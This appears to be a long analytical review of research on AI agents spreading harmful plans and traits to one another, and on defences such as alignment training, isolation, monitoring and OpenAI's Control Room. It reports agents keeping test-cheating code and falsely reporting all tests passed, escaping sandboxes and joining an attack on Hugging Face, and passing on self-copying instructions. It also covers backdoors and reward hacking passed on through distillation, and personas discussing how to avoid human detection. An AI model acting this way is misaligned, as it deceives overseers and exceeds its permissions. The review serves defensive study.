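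*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) offers more favorable evidence for training. It tested 18 models in small teams with a scripted teammate who causes a problem. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone, so a failure reflects how the model handled the teammate. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed at least 93% of the tests in which a teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut or asked for help hiding misconduct. Seven open-weight models resisted the unsafe pressure in 75% of tests.

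The same flagship models passed 97% of tasks when they started them themselves, but 81% when they took over the same tasks from a weaker model that had already cheated or written a false record. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 took over code with an added line that returned a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test. It called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that every test passed.

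To pass a takeover, a model had to find the problem, repair it and tell the team, not just decline to join in. Some failures were probably oversights, because when models were shown exactly what had changed, an edited test file remained in only 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 of 18 without that help. But code written to cheat on a particular test still remained in 16 of 24 runs with the help, compared with 22 of 24 without it.

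The gap varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93% against unsafe pressure and 64% on takeovers, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 98% on both. A developer can apparently build a model that handles both, but a good score on the first doesn't guarantee a good score on the second. How a teammate presents the harm also matters. Opus 5.5's instructions forbade changing the tests, but it approved a change three times when a teammate had already switched off a faulty test and only needed it to sign off. It refused every time when the check protected people from harm.

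### Pressure from a group

A plan can also gain influence because several agents support it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a model answered a question alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. Peers who all gave a wrong answer increased switches from right to wrong much more than peers who all gave the right answer increased switches from wrong to right. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that conformity also depends on the peers' identity. Labeling peers with safety credentials changed how much models conformed but didn't stop them from conforming. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effects of identity.

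Changing an answer is far from doing harm. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports a result somewhat closer to harm, in an environment where one agent's persuasion shifted another's safety research in the direction the first agent wanted.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, compared how agents behave in isolation and in groups. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, decided whether to pass a security alert to a person or dismiss it. They met in random pairs, and each remembered its last five meetings. For two borderline alerts that differed in one minor record, the probability of dismissal differed by 0.043 when an agent worked alone and by 0.28, in the opposite direction, when it worked in a group. When the evidence was clear, groups stayed close to what the isolated agent preferred. These results suggest that individual tests fail mainly when the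 evidence is ambiguous.

The researchers could still predict how a group would respond to attackers, by using records of the group's ordinary behavior. From those records they calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when it remembers d dismissals among its last five partners. Suppose k of N agents are attackers who always dismiss, and the others dismiss with probability m. The chance that a remembered partner dismissed the alert is then roughly

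φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N

The forecast is the value of m that reproduces itself:

m = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

where C(5, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the five memories. With two, four and five attackers, the forecasts for the honest agents were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%. The observed rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. An operator might therefore learn a good deal about a group's weaknesses by watching it work normally, without staging an attack.

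Average behavior moved back toward its original level after the attackers left. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiments, by contrast, an accepted claim persisted after the agents that had promoted it were gone. Neither result is strong evidence about frontier agents. Magistrali and Shani told their agents that matching a partner earned a reward, and dismissing the alert in their forecasts was not clearly wrong. Their main experiments show that a group told to agree can amplify a doubtful judgment, but not that it will abandon a firm safety rule.

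### Whether a protective warning counts for training

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the best example of alignment training that carries over to harmful content from other agents. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, it refused the planted instructions and warned the agent it was supposed to infect, even though the researchers had not given it a warning. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped passing on harmful actions only when the researchers added their warning paragraph.

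The second result supports both sides. An operator can add the paragraph without the developer's help, but it works only because training taught the model to follow it. Peigné and colleagues' experiments suggest that this depends on the model, since written safety instructions helped most of the models they tested but not GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Haiku could probably already recognize this kind of message but didn't do so by default. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that further training could make the recognition automatic, as it seems to be in Sonnet. It also shows that Haiku's existing training was not enough. An operator can add the warning today without further training, but it isn't an independent defense, because it relies on the same judgment as the training does.

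Researchers could test whether a warning depends on alignment training by giving a model the same warning before and after removing its refusals. If the warning stops working, its effect depended on the training. Either way, a warning about messages that ask to be copied may not help much against an inherited plan that makes no such request. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* argues that such goals are harder to defend against because the second agent receives them as its own trusted record, not as another agent's attempt to persuade it. An instruction to check every inherited action against current permissions might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

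### An experiment that could settle the point

Agents that behave well alone resist some harmful content from other agents, but not all of it. Flagship models usually resist a teammate that openly pushes for something unsafe, but they are much less reliable when the harmful content appears in their own notes or in work already in progress. No one has varied the training while holding everything else constant, so it is unclear whether training agents to behave well when working alone also makes them resist other agents, or whether developers have to train that resistance separately.

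Wu and colleagues call for matched tests before and after training, and for population experiments that track which session read what. A decisive experiment could combine the two. Developers would keep one model as a baseline and train two copies of it, one on ordinary tasks and direct harmful requests, and the other on those plus harmful plans from other agents. They would test whether each of the three models takes the same harmful actions when prompted by a temptation during ordinary work, a user's request, a peer's message or an inherited session, with and without a warning. They would then connect copies of each model in populations, introduce harmful content and count how many others each affected agent goes on to affect.

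The inference from isolated tests is sound if the first kind of training lowers adoption from peers and the reproduction number about as much as the second, but low failure rates in isolation are misleading if it improves only the first two forms. If a warning helps the trained copies much more than the original, that would confirm that the warning's effect depends on training.

The test would have to be larger than those so far. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between adoption rates of 20% and 40% requires about 80 independent trials per condition, and repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent. The harmful plans should also come from failures that occurred naturally in several models, since recipients may respond differently to plans that researchers deliberately produced with a single modified model.

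## Which threats each kind of defense addresses

In a large population of agents, one agent can inherit a harmful plan from another. Harmful influence can also travel through training data or human users, and some threats arise without anything passing between agents. The table compares the two families of defense on seven threats. Its entries are judgments, because most experiments so far have tested a single defense against a single threat.

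| Threat | Alignment training | Propagation defenses |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model acting alone toward a long-term aim | Main defense | Little effect, apart from limiting what the model can reach |
| An attacker's self-copying instruction | Strong in some models, weak in others | Strong, especially a specific warning or fixed limits in software |
| A harmful goal that arises in shared memory | Makes such goals rarer, but weaker once a note exists | Main defense |
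| A misaligned agent that recruits others | Strong if the recruits are better trained than the recruiter | Strong on known channels, weak on channels the agents find or build |
| Traits passed through apparently harmless text or training data | Uncertain, and training can itself be the route | Content filters are weak, but records of which model wrote the data may help |
| Many copies of one model failing alike without contact | Main defense | Firebreaks do nothing, but monitoring can reveal the pattern |
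| Personas that spread through users and the public web | Probably the main defense | Limited, because no operator controls the channels |

### Lone models, planted instructions and shared memory

A model with a long-term aim of its own can do serious harm without influencing any other agent. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a secret loyalty, which behaves normally unless it can subtly promote a particular person or government. Filters and resets don't help, because the aim is in the weights. Separate memory stores make it harder for one session to continue another's work, but copies with the same aim may pursue similar plans without communicating.

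Agents that adopt an attacker's self-copying instruction may have no bad aims. Both kinds of defense help against such instructions. In the chain experiments, some trained models rejected them unprompted, and a short warning protected others. Training has an advantage over filters on channels the operator doesn't know about.

Training defends against harmful goals that arise in shared memory mainly by reducing how often agents write them down. Agents that had done no harm often followed harmful notes from an earlier session, so training that only prevents bad behavior on ordinary tasks leaves later sessions exposed to such notes. Separate memory stores and periodic deletion work even if no agent recognizes the goal as harmful.

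### An agent that recruits others

An agent that deliberately recruits other agents is harder to stop than a fixed text because it can try another argument when the first one fails, look for the most receptive agents, and choose a channel that nobody monitors. Filters are likely to do worse against it, as they did against attackers who could adapt.

An agent can spread self-copying content without lying. In one transcript from Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent carrying a self-copying cryptocurrency advertisement told another agent that the text used pressure tactics and that it was free to decline. The second agent had warned that it would refuse anything deceptive or manipulative, but it responded favorably to the first agent's honesty, adopted the text and saved it to its identity file. A defense that checks only for deception would probably have missed this exchange.

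How much alignment training helps depends on which AIs are being recruited. AIs that run on a better-trained model than the recruiter's can refuse and report the recruiter. Copies of the recruiter may already share its aims and need only an opportunity to coordinate, so blocking communication between them is the more useful defense, provided it covers every channel.

A barrier between two groups of agents achieves little if both can write to the same public web page, and this route is easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the edit history of DSEWiki, a public wiki, which found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of the posts shared answers to tasks and ways around restrictions. Anyone can claim to be an OpenAI agent, but the claim is credible here because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used such a wiki.

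### Traits hidden in training data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. The researchers told a teacher model, in its system prompt, that it loved a certain animal.
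2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 replies.
4. They trained a student, which started as a copy of the same model, on those replies without the teacher's system prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal.

In one of the stronger results, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training.

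*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that partly explains the effect. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes, whatever its content, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will pass on a noticeable trait. The shared starting point does seem to matter in practice. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original experiments a love of owls passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

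Dubiński and colleagues transferred traits more worrying than a fondness for wolves. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names or no name. Behavior that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor, and a test that doesn't include the trigger will miss it.

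In another experiment, a teacher model's internal activity was modified so that it cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. When the numbers came from an unmodified teacher, or from one modified at random, students hacked in at most 7.3% of games. The hacking therefore came from training on that particular teacher's numbers, not from training on numbers in general.

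Most of these students learned from more than the teacher's text. In the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment, they learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step. A developer training a new model on its own older one could get those probabilities, but text collected from the web doesn't include them. Some traits passed through text alone. One student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it was trained on answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher skilled at counting letters. A version of the backdoor also passed through text, but the student needed 4.5 million number sequences.

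Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was usually strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. The wolf student's 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect occurs without it. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. It is unclear how much hidden transmission occurs when large developers train their main models.

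If a teacher model passes a trait to a student through its data, filtering by content is a poor defense. A filter checks the meaning of each item, but the trait is in slight statistical preferences spread across thousands of items, such as which numbers the teacher tends to choose. Tracking provenance looks more promising. A developer that records which model wrote each piece of data can leave out a suspect model's output, or generate the data with a model that has a different base from the student's.

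Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. The developer has the suspect teacher write several datasets on different tasks, trains a copy of the same base model on each, and records how the weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills for different tasks should vary. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

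S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how the changes differ between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less importance to changes that vary a lot. The developer then exaggerates the estimated direction to see what the model starts talking about, and removes it if it is harmful. In tests with animal preferences on a small Qwen model, this method recovered the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance.

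The method always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. That assumption is reasonable for a love of owls, but a tendency to cheat could raise a model's scores on many tasks and be hard to separate from skill. A backdoor might stay hidden even when exaggerated if nobody tries the trigger.

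### Hidden influence in conversation

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, looked for a similar effect between agents that only talk to each other, without any training. They first tried every three-digit number in a model's system prompt to find those that made it more likely to name a certain animal. The number 613, for example, made one model favor lions. They then told the first of six agents to love such a number and to spread that love. Each agent talked only to the next in the chain, and afterwards the researchers asked all six about their favorite animal. Fewer than 1% of conversations mentioned the animal, and the researchers excluded those.

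After conversations about numbers linked to lions, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often as after similar conversations about random numbers. The ratio was 6.3 for the second agent and 2.1 for the last agent in the chain. The effect on the last agent was statistically significant for three of the ten animals tested.

These ratios make the effect sound larger than it is. With the strongest number, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as an agent that had held no conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100%, an agent that had held no conversation must have named lions in less than 0.08% of its answers. The last agent named them 9.4 times as often as that, still less than 1% of its answers.

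The researchers also chose numbers that made a model more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the average accuracy gap between the "truthful" and "deceitful" numbers fell from 1.0 percentage point for the first agent to 0.4 for the last. The gap between the best and worst individual numbers fell from 1.8 points to 1.3. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% without one to about 74% for the last agent, even with the truthful numbers. The conference version of *Thought Virus* replaced "viral misalignment" in its title with "spreading subliminal biases", which describes these results better.

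Weckbecker and colleagues argue that this kind of influence can get past both filters and paraphrasing, but they don't report testing either defense. A filter for harmful content has only a conversation about a number to check, and a paraphrase will usually keep the number. The first agent had instructions to spread its preference, so a warning about messages that ask to be passed on might have worked. Removing irrelevant numbers would also stop this version. The links between numbers and animals differ from model to model, so a chain of different models would probably weaken the effect further.

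### Many copies failing alike

Copies of one model can fail together without influencing each other, because they share the same weights and often have the same instructions and similar tasks. Whatever causes one to fail may cause hundreds to fail on the same day. A firebreak that stops content from spreading between copies can't help, because each copy would have failed alone. An operator can check for this by giving the task to copies that have had no contact with the others. If the isolated copies fail about as often as the rest, contagion is probably not the main cause.

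Using several different models might limit the damage from a shared flaw. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents on one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that would make every agent fail on a new kind of task. If the company divides the agents equally among four models, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one group of 250 fails rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, but the chance that all 1,000 fail drops to one in 100 million. The expected number of failures is 10 either way, so diversity helps mainly if one large failure is worse than several small ones, or if the working agents can catch the others' mistakes.

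Different developers train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so the models probably share some weaknesses. Each additional model also gives an attacker another chance to find a weak one.

Model diversity may also help against spread. If a text works on only one of k models, and the models are equally common among agents that mix evenly, the reproduction number falls from R₀ to R₀/k. With four models, an R₀ of 4 would fall to 1. But a text in plain language often works on more than one model. Harmful instructions that Papadopoulos and colleagues selected on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash. Diversity therefore seems more promising against hidden transmission, where the influence depends on a particular model's quirks. Each team would have to mix models, since a team that uses only one susceptible model gets no protection from variety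 elsewhere.

Training deals with common failures more directly, because one update can correct every copy that receives it. Wu and colleagues also name shared prompts as a cause of clustered failures, and an operator can correct the prompts without retraining the model. Introducing a new model to a few agents at a time could let the operator notice a flaw before it affects all of them. Once many copies are failing, suspending every agent on that model makes more sense than quarantining them one by one.

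### Personas that spread through people

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the spread of "spiral personas", chatbot personalities that tend to use mystical language and spiral symbols. A user forms a relationship with such a persona and then posts texts online that can bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Those posts may later end up in new models' training data.

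The post relies on observations by Adele Lopez, who documented personas passing between models, AI systems exchanging encoded messages, and explicit discussion of how to avoid human detection. Lopez observed this mostly in OpenAI's GPT-4o after an update to its memory. These cases show that such exchanges took place, but not how common they were or what caused them.

Most of the rest is conjecture, based on the idea from parasitology that a parasite's harm to its host depends on how it spreads. The post considers four routes:

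- A persona that depends on a long relationship with one user should do relatively little harm, because it needs the user to keep coming back.
- One that spreads through users' posts can do more harm, because the user only has to function long enough to post.
- One that spreads through training data can do the most, because the user's condition no longer matters after the text is online.
- One that spreads directly between AI systems has no need to spare humans, although it may not harm them either.

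On this view, a pattern of text spreads, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could sincerely wish its user well while the pattern behind it spreads in a harmful way. If so, neither training models to have good intentions nor checking them for deception would be enough.

One commenter on the post suggests a simpler explanation that doesn't require anything like a parasite. Training that rewards engagement may have taught the model that vaguely spiritual talk keeps some users interested. If so, different training would remove the cause, while filtering users' posts would do little. The same commenter believed that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone, which would fit this explanation. Other commenters had also noticed a decline, but they had not counted cases systematically or established whether the decline coincided with the model's retirement.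 The post predicts that distinct strains should appear for different routes, and says that if the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

Laboratory evidence offers some support for the idea that certain language is associated with a text's ability to spread. When Papadopoulos and colleagues selected texts for this ability, themes such as resonance, echoes, mirrors, consciousness and science-fiction role-play kept appearing, whatever idea the texts promoted. However, a language model wrote the variants, so the themes may partly reflect how that model tends to write.

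Operators cannot stop self-propagating texts from spreading between people who read the same forum. Developers can change how their models respond to these texts, adjust the memory features that let a persona persist, and filter the texts out of training data. *Persona Parasitology* recommends this filtering but warns against removing all personality from models. It also predicts that training models to deny having a persona would mostly fail and might backfire.

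### How one defense can weaken or support the other

Isolation can hide evidence of misalignment. METR learned much of what it knows about the attack on Hugging Face from a board where the agents wrote to each other. Had OpenAI isolated them completely, the attack would probably have been much smaller. But each transcript might have shown only one agent looking for a way to cheat, and nobody would have learned how readily hundreds of them would join an attack on an outside company. A developer would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of spread that the training had worked. Quarantine creates a similar problem. Wu and colleagues point out that a session that stops because somebody reset it doesn't show that the model can correct itself. Developers can reduce these problems by saving transcripts before a reset and by also testing agents together in a closed environment, without the usual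 barriers between them.

Harmful content can get past a quarantine through training data. An operator may shut down every affected agent but keep their transcripts, and a developer may later train the next model on them. In one of the coding teams run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent told another that even if someone erased or corrected them, their ideas would remain in the training data of future models. The agent was probably elaborating on a theme and had no plan to do this, but content can spread this way.

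Removing the obviously harmful passages from training data might not be enough. In the wolf experiment, the teacher's preference was only in its system prompt, but training on the teacher's output put it into the student's weights. An agent influenced by a harmful text might pass on that influence in the same way through ordinary-looking work, and once it was in a model's weights, a reset would no longer remove it. Nobody has shown this for a harmful plan picked up from another agent, but the possibility is a good reason to keep all of an affected agent's output out of training until someone has reviewed it.

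Yet some of those transcripts are valuable. Wu and colleagues want developers to train models on captured failures, so the models learn to abandon a bad plan they have already adopted. The developer would need to reward the correction without teaching the model to imitate the failure that came before it. A model built on a different base model could write the corrections, which should reduce the risk of passing on a hidden trait.

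Well-trained agents can also help contain an infection. In the chain experiments, warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to clean their identity files. One infected agent replaced the harmful text with a note that another agent had spotted it, along with instructions to consult others when unsure and to assume that its own files could be compromised. In the epidemic model, contact with the resistant agent raised the infected agent's recovery rate, so cutting every link would have prevented this recovery.

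A firebreak could therefore leave one narrow channel open for reports to a person or a monitor. Letting agents correct each other directly is riskier, because such a correction is a message that persuades an agent to rewrite its permanent instructions, and an attacker could send a harmful message that looks just like it.

### An experiment with training, isolation, both and neither

Wu and colleagues propose a matched comparison of training only, isolation only, both, and neither, but have not yet run it. The training would teach agents to reject unsafe plans from others and abandon any they have already adopted. The isolation would close unintended channels and contain affected sessions.

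The researchers would need to plant the same harmful plan in every population. If they waited for an agent to go wrong by itself, the trained populations might produce so few harmful plans that there would be little spread to measure. A separate set of runs without a planted plan could show how often each model starts something harmful. In both sets, they would have to record what each session read, to distinguish harmful behavior that spread between agents from the same failure arising independently in several copies of a model.

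| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Training alone does about as well as both, and isolation alone does little | Agents' resistance limits the spread, or the isolation left a path open |
| Isolation alone does about as well as both, and training alone does little | Contact limits the spread, and the training did not lower adoption of this content |
| Each helps, and both together help most | The two defenses complement each other |
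| Either one alone stops the spread | The second defense is a backup in case the first fails |
| Both together do worse than the better one alone | The defenses interfere, perhaps because isolation blocks warnings between agents |
| All four conditions look the same | The failures have a common cause, or neither defense changed what it was supposed to change |

The epidemic model predicts the third result if each defense is only moderately effective, because it can take both to bring the reproduction number below 1. A researcher who tested only one defense at a time might wrongly conclude that neither was worth having.

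The first and last rows each allow two explanations, so the researchers would also have to check the defenses themselves. They can use fresh markers to test whether the isolated agents were really isolated, and expose single agents to the plan to see whether training lowered adoption. Wu and colleagues also want to measure how well the agents do their legitimate work, since a population that refuses every message would look very safe even if it did none of that work.

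The experiment would be expensive because agents in the same population influence each other, so each population counts as only one trial. Distinguishing a 40% rate of large outbreaks from a 20% rate would take about 80 trials per condition. That would require 320 populations, or 32,000 agents with 100 in each population. The experiment would also provide little evidence about hidden traits or a model that pursues its aims alone, so researchers would need different tests for those.

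## Whether safety programs neglect defenses against spread

Developers neglect defenses against spread only if extra effort on them would reduce risk more than the same effort elsewhere, for instance on better alignment training. Low spending alone doesn't show neglect, since the problem may be small or cheap to fix. By that test, some of the criticism from 2025 is out of date, because OpenAI has since spent heavily on containing agents inside its own research systems. The criticism is more convincing for networks that connect different companies' agents, and for basic measurement of how far harmful content spreads.

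### Why counting effort is not enough

The epidemic model shows what someone would need to know to make the comparison. When the reproduction number R₀ is below 1, the expected number of affected agents is roughly

Mp / (1 − R₀)

where Mp is the expected number of seeds, from M decisions with seed probability p. Lowering p by 1% lowers the total by 1%. Lowering R₀ by 1% lowers the total by about 0.1% if R₀ is 0.1, by 1% if it is 0.5, and by about 8% if it is 0.9. If the two improvements cost the same, work on spread is the better investment once R₀ is above 0.5. The formula fails when R₀ is above 1. Well above 1, small improvements achieve little, but one that is large enough to bring R₀ below 1 is worth a great deal.

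Nobody has measured R₀ for agents doing real work, so nobody can say with confidence which of these cases applies. Counting papers or staff can't replace that measurement. Deciding what to count would also be hard, because training agents to resist each other's plans lowers R₀ but would appear in a budget as alignment work.

Economic incentives are a reason to expect defenses against spread to be most neglected where agents with different owners interact. With R₀ at 0.9, one seed leads to an average of ten affected agents, including itself. If the other nine belong to other companies, the company that prevents the seed gets only a tenth of the benefit. A company would suffer all the harm from an outbreak confined to its own agents, so it has a much stronger reason to prevent one.

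### The claim from 2025

In the May 2025 post for Redwood Research, Mallen wrote that, as far as he knew, no frontier AI company had mentioned addressing anything like memetic spread in its safety policies or research. By contrast, he estimated, without a survey, that dozens or hundreds of researchers were studying scheming that arises during training. He expected attention to memetic spread to grow once long-term memory became more central to how companies deploy AI.

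The part about research no longer holds, because Papadopoulos and colleagues at Anthropic have studied content that survives in agents' memory, which is close to what Mallen had in mind. But they planted the content, so their work doesn't test his more specific worry about values that a model develops during deployment.

### What company policies cover

The part about safety policies has held up better. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. That was three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the policy doesn't reflect what developers learned from the attack. It sets out four thresholds at which a developer should take stronger precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one AI that can automate research. None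 is about harmful content spreading between agents.

The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to covering spread. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic includes systems inadvertently directed toward sabotage, which could cover an agent that picked up a bad plan from another agent's notes. The recommended precautions would also help against spread. They include dividing up internal systems so that no AI has too many opportunities for sabotage, reviewing code, and monitoring or restricting what AI does inside the company.

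For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic plans a state it calls "eyes on everything." The company would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by people or AI systems. If the logs recorded which agent read what, they could help investigators trace an outbreak. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public aims that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

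A more basic problem is that Anthropic assesses risk largely model by model. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with evidence about the capabilities and behavior of each model it covers. Spread also depends on how agents are connected, which such a report could miss. Anthropic could add spread to the threats it assesses in the next report without rewriting its policy, because each report already has to explain how the company chose those threats.

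OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has a similar structure. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could be much more willing than its predecessor to adopt another agent's plan without being more capable in any of these areas. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, and procedures for investigating and reporting serious incidents. An outbreak among agents would fit under loss of control, but having that category doesn't ensure that anyone measures spread.

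The prompt-injection scores in Anthropic's system cards are useful evidence about whether an agent would adopt a planted instruction, but they don't show whether the agent would pass it on, or whether a later session would find it in memory and act on it.

A risk that companies leave out of their safety frameworks may also be missing from the law. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Mallen's claim about policies remains unsettled for the industry as a whole, because documents from two companies can't show what Google DeepMind and other developers do.

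### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI has changed its practice more than its formal framework. Before the attack, its protections focused mainly on models' effects on the outside world. In its August account, OpenAI said its sandboxes restricted what code a model could run and whether its actions could affect anything outside. That description does not mention contact between agents, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

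In the new monitoring system, small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the monitored model's reasoning and tool use. Automated investigators can then read the whole transcript and alert a person. The Next Web reports that the system requires about 20% more computing and that OpenAI has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. That is a large increase, but the system is used to catch every kind of misbehavior, and only some of that involves spread.

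OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July to test the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

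These times are short relative to the spread in the July episode, when more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours. If that took four hours and growth was steady, the number of agents rose by a factor of 50^(1/4), or about 2.7, every hour. At that rate, one agent would have become 1.3 on average in the 18 minutes before a person started reviewing the September alert, and fewer than two after 30 minutes.

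The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened in July. Both alarms also followed breaches of a technical boundary, which are conspicuous. A bad plan that spread through ordinary progress notes might not trigger an alarm until many agents had adopted it.

OpenAI can now act quickly once someone decides to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that gives every research job its own identifier. Before a model produces output, the software running it sends Control Room a request for permission. If someone has stopped the job, the request fails and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it is working again. OpenAI applied that rule to its frontier research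 in November 2026 and was about to extend it to the rest. The monitoring model can also trigger a stop, so OpenAI doesn't have to wait for a person to respond.

OpenAI has also separated its agents more thoroughly. In October it stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training and most evaluations, and built a stored copy of web material for them to use instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that only authorized agents may now communicate with each other.

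OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, break out of their environments, or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This directly tests containment between agents, which is the kind of work critics said was missing. The problems it has found include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication across isolated tasks, according to the headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI fixed flaws in several of the virtual machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate. The results suggest that operators can't assume separation is ever complete, which is a reason to keep training agents to resist each other's plans.

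The table relates these changes to the epidemic model, in which λ is the contact rate, γ the recovery rate and q the chance of adoption.

| Change at OpenAI | Quantity it should affect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in frontier training | Lower λ through outside services | Agents have found other ways to communicate |
| Communication only between authorized agents | Lower λ | Authorized agents can still mislead each other |
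| Monitoring of all frontier training runs and evaluations | Higher γ | Content that looks like ordinary work may not raise an alarm |
| Central control over research jobs | Higher γ | It doesn't cover agents that customers run elsewhere |
| Stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training | Lower p, perhaps lower q | Tests of agents working alone may not predict q |

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real systems, which raised similar concerns. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet in October, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. That should close one route between agents, but OpenAI's changes go much further.

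### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write them routinely. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because the behavior of new AI systems is harder to predict than an aircraft's. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

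By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes. Control Room also requires an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. These justifications could be a good place to address spread, because their writers have to consider the particular job's agents and connections as well as the model.

How much it helps will depend on what reviewers ask for. A convincing case against spread would need at least a test showing that isolated agents can't exchange information, a measured rate at which agents adopt a harmful plan from a peer, and a measured time from the first sign of trouble to a complete stop. OpenAI has published evidence on the first and third. A company needs the second to know whether its alignment training protects agents from each other, and without it the case would have to assume that the training does.

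### Research outside the frontier companies

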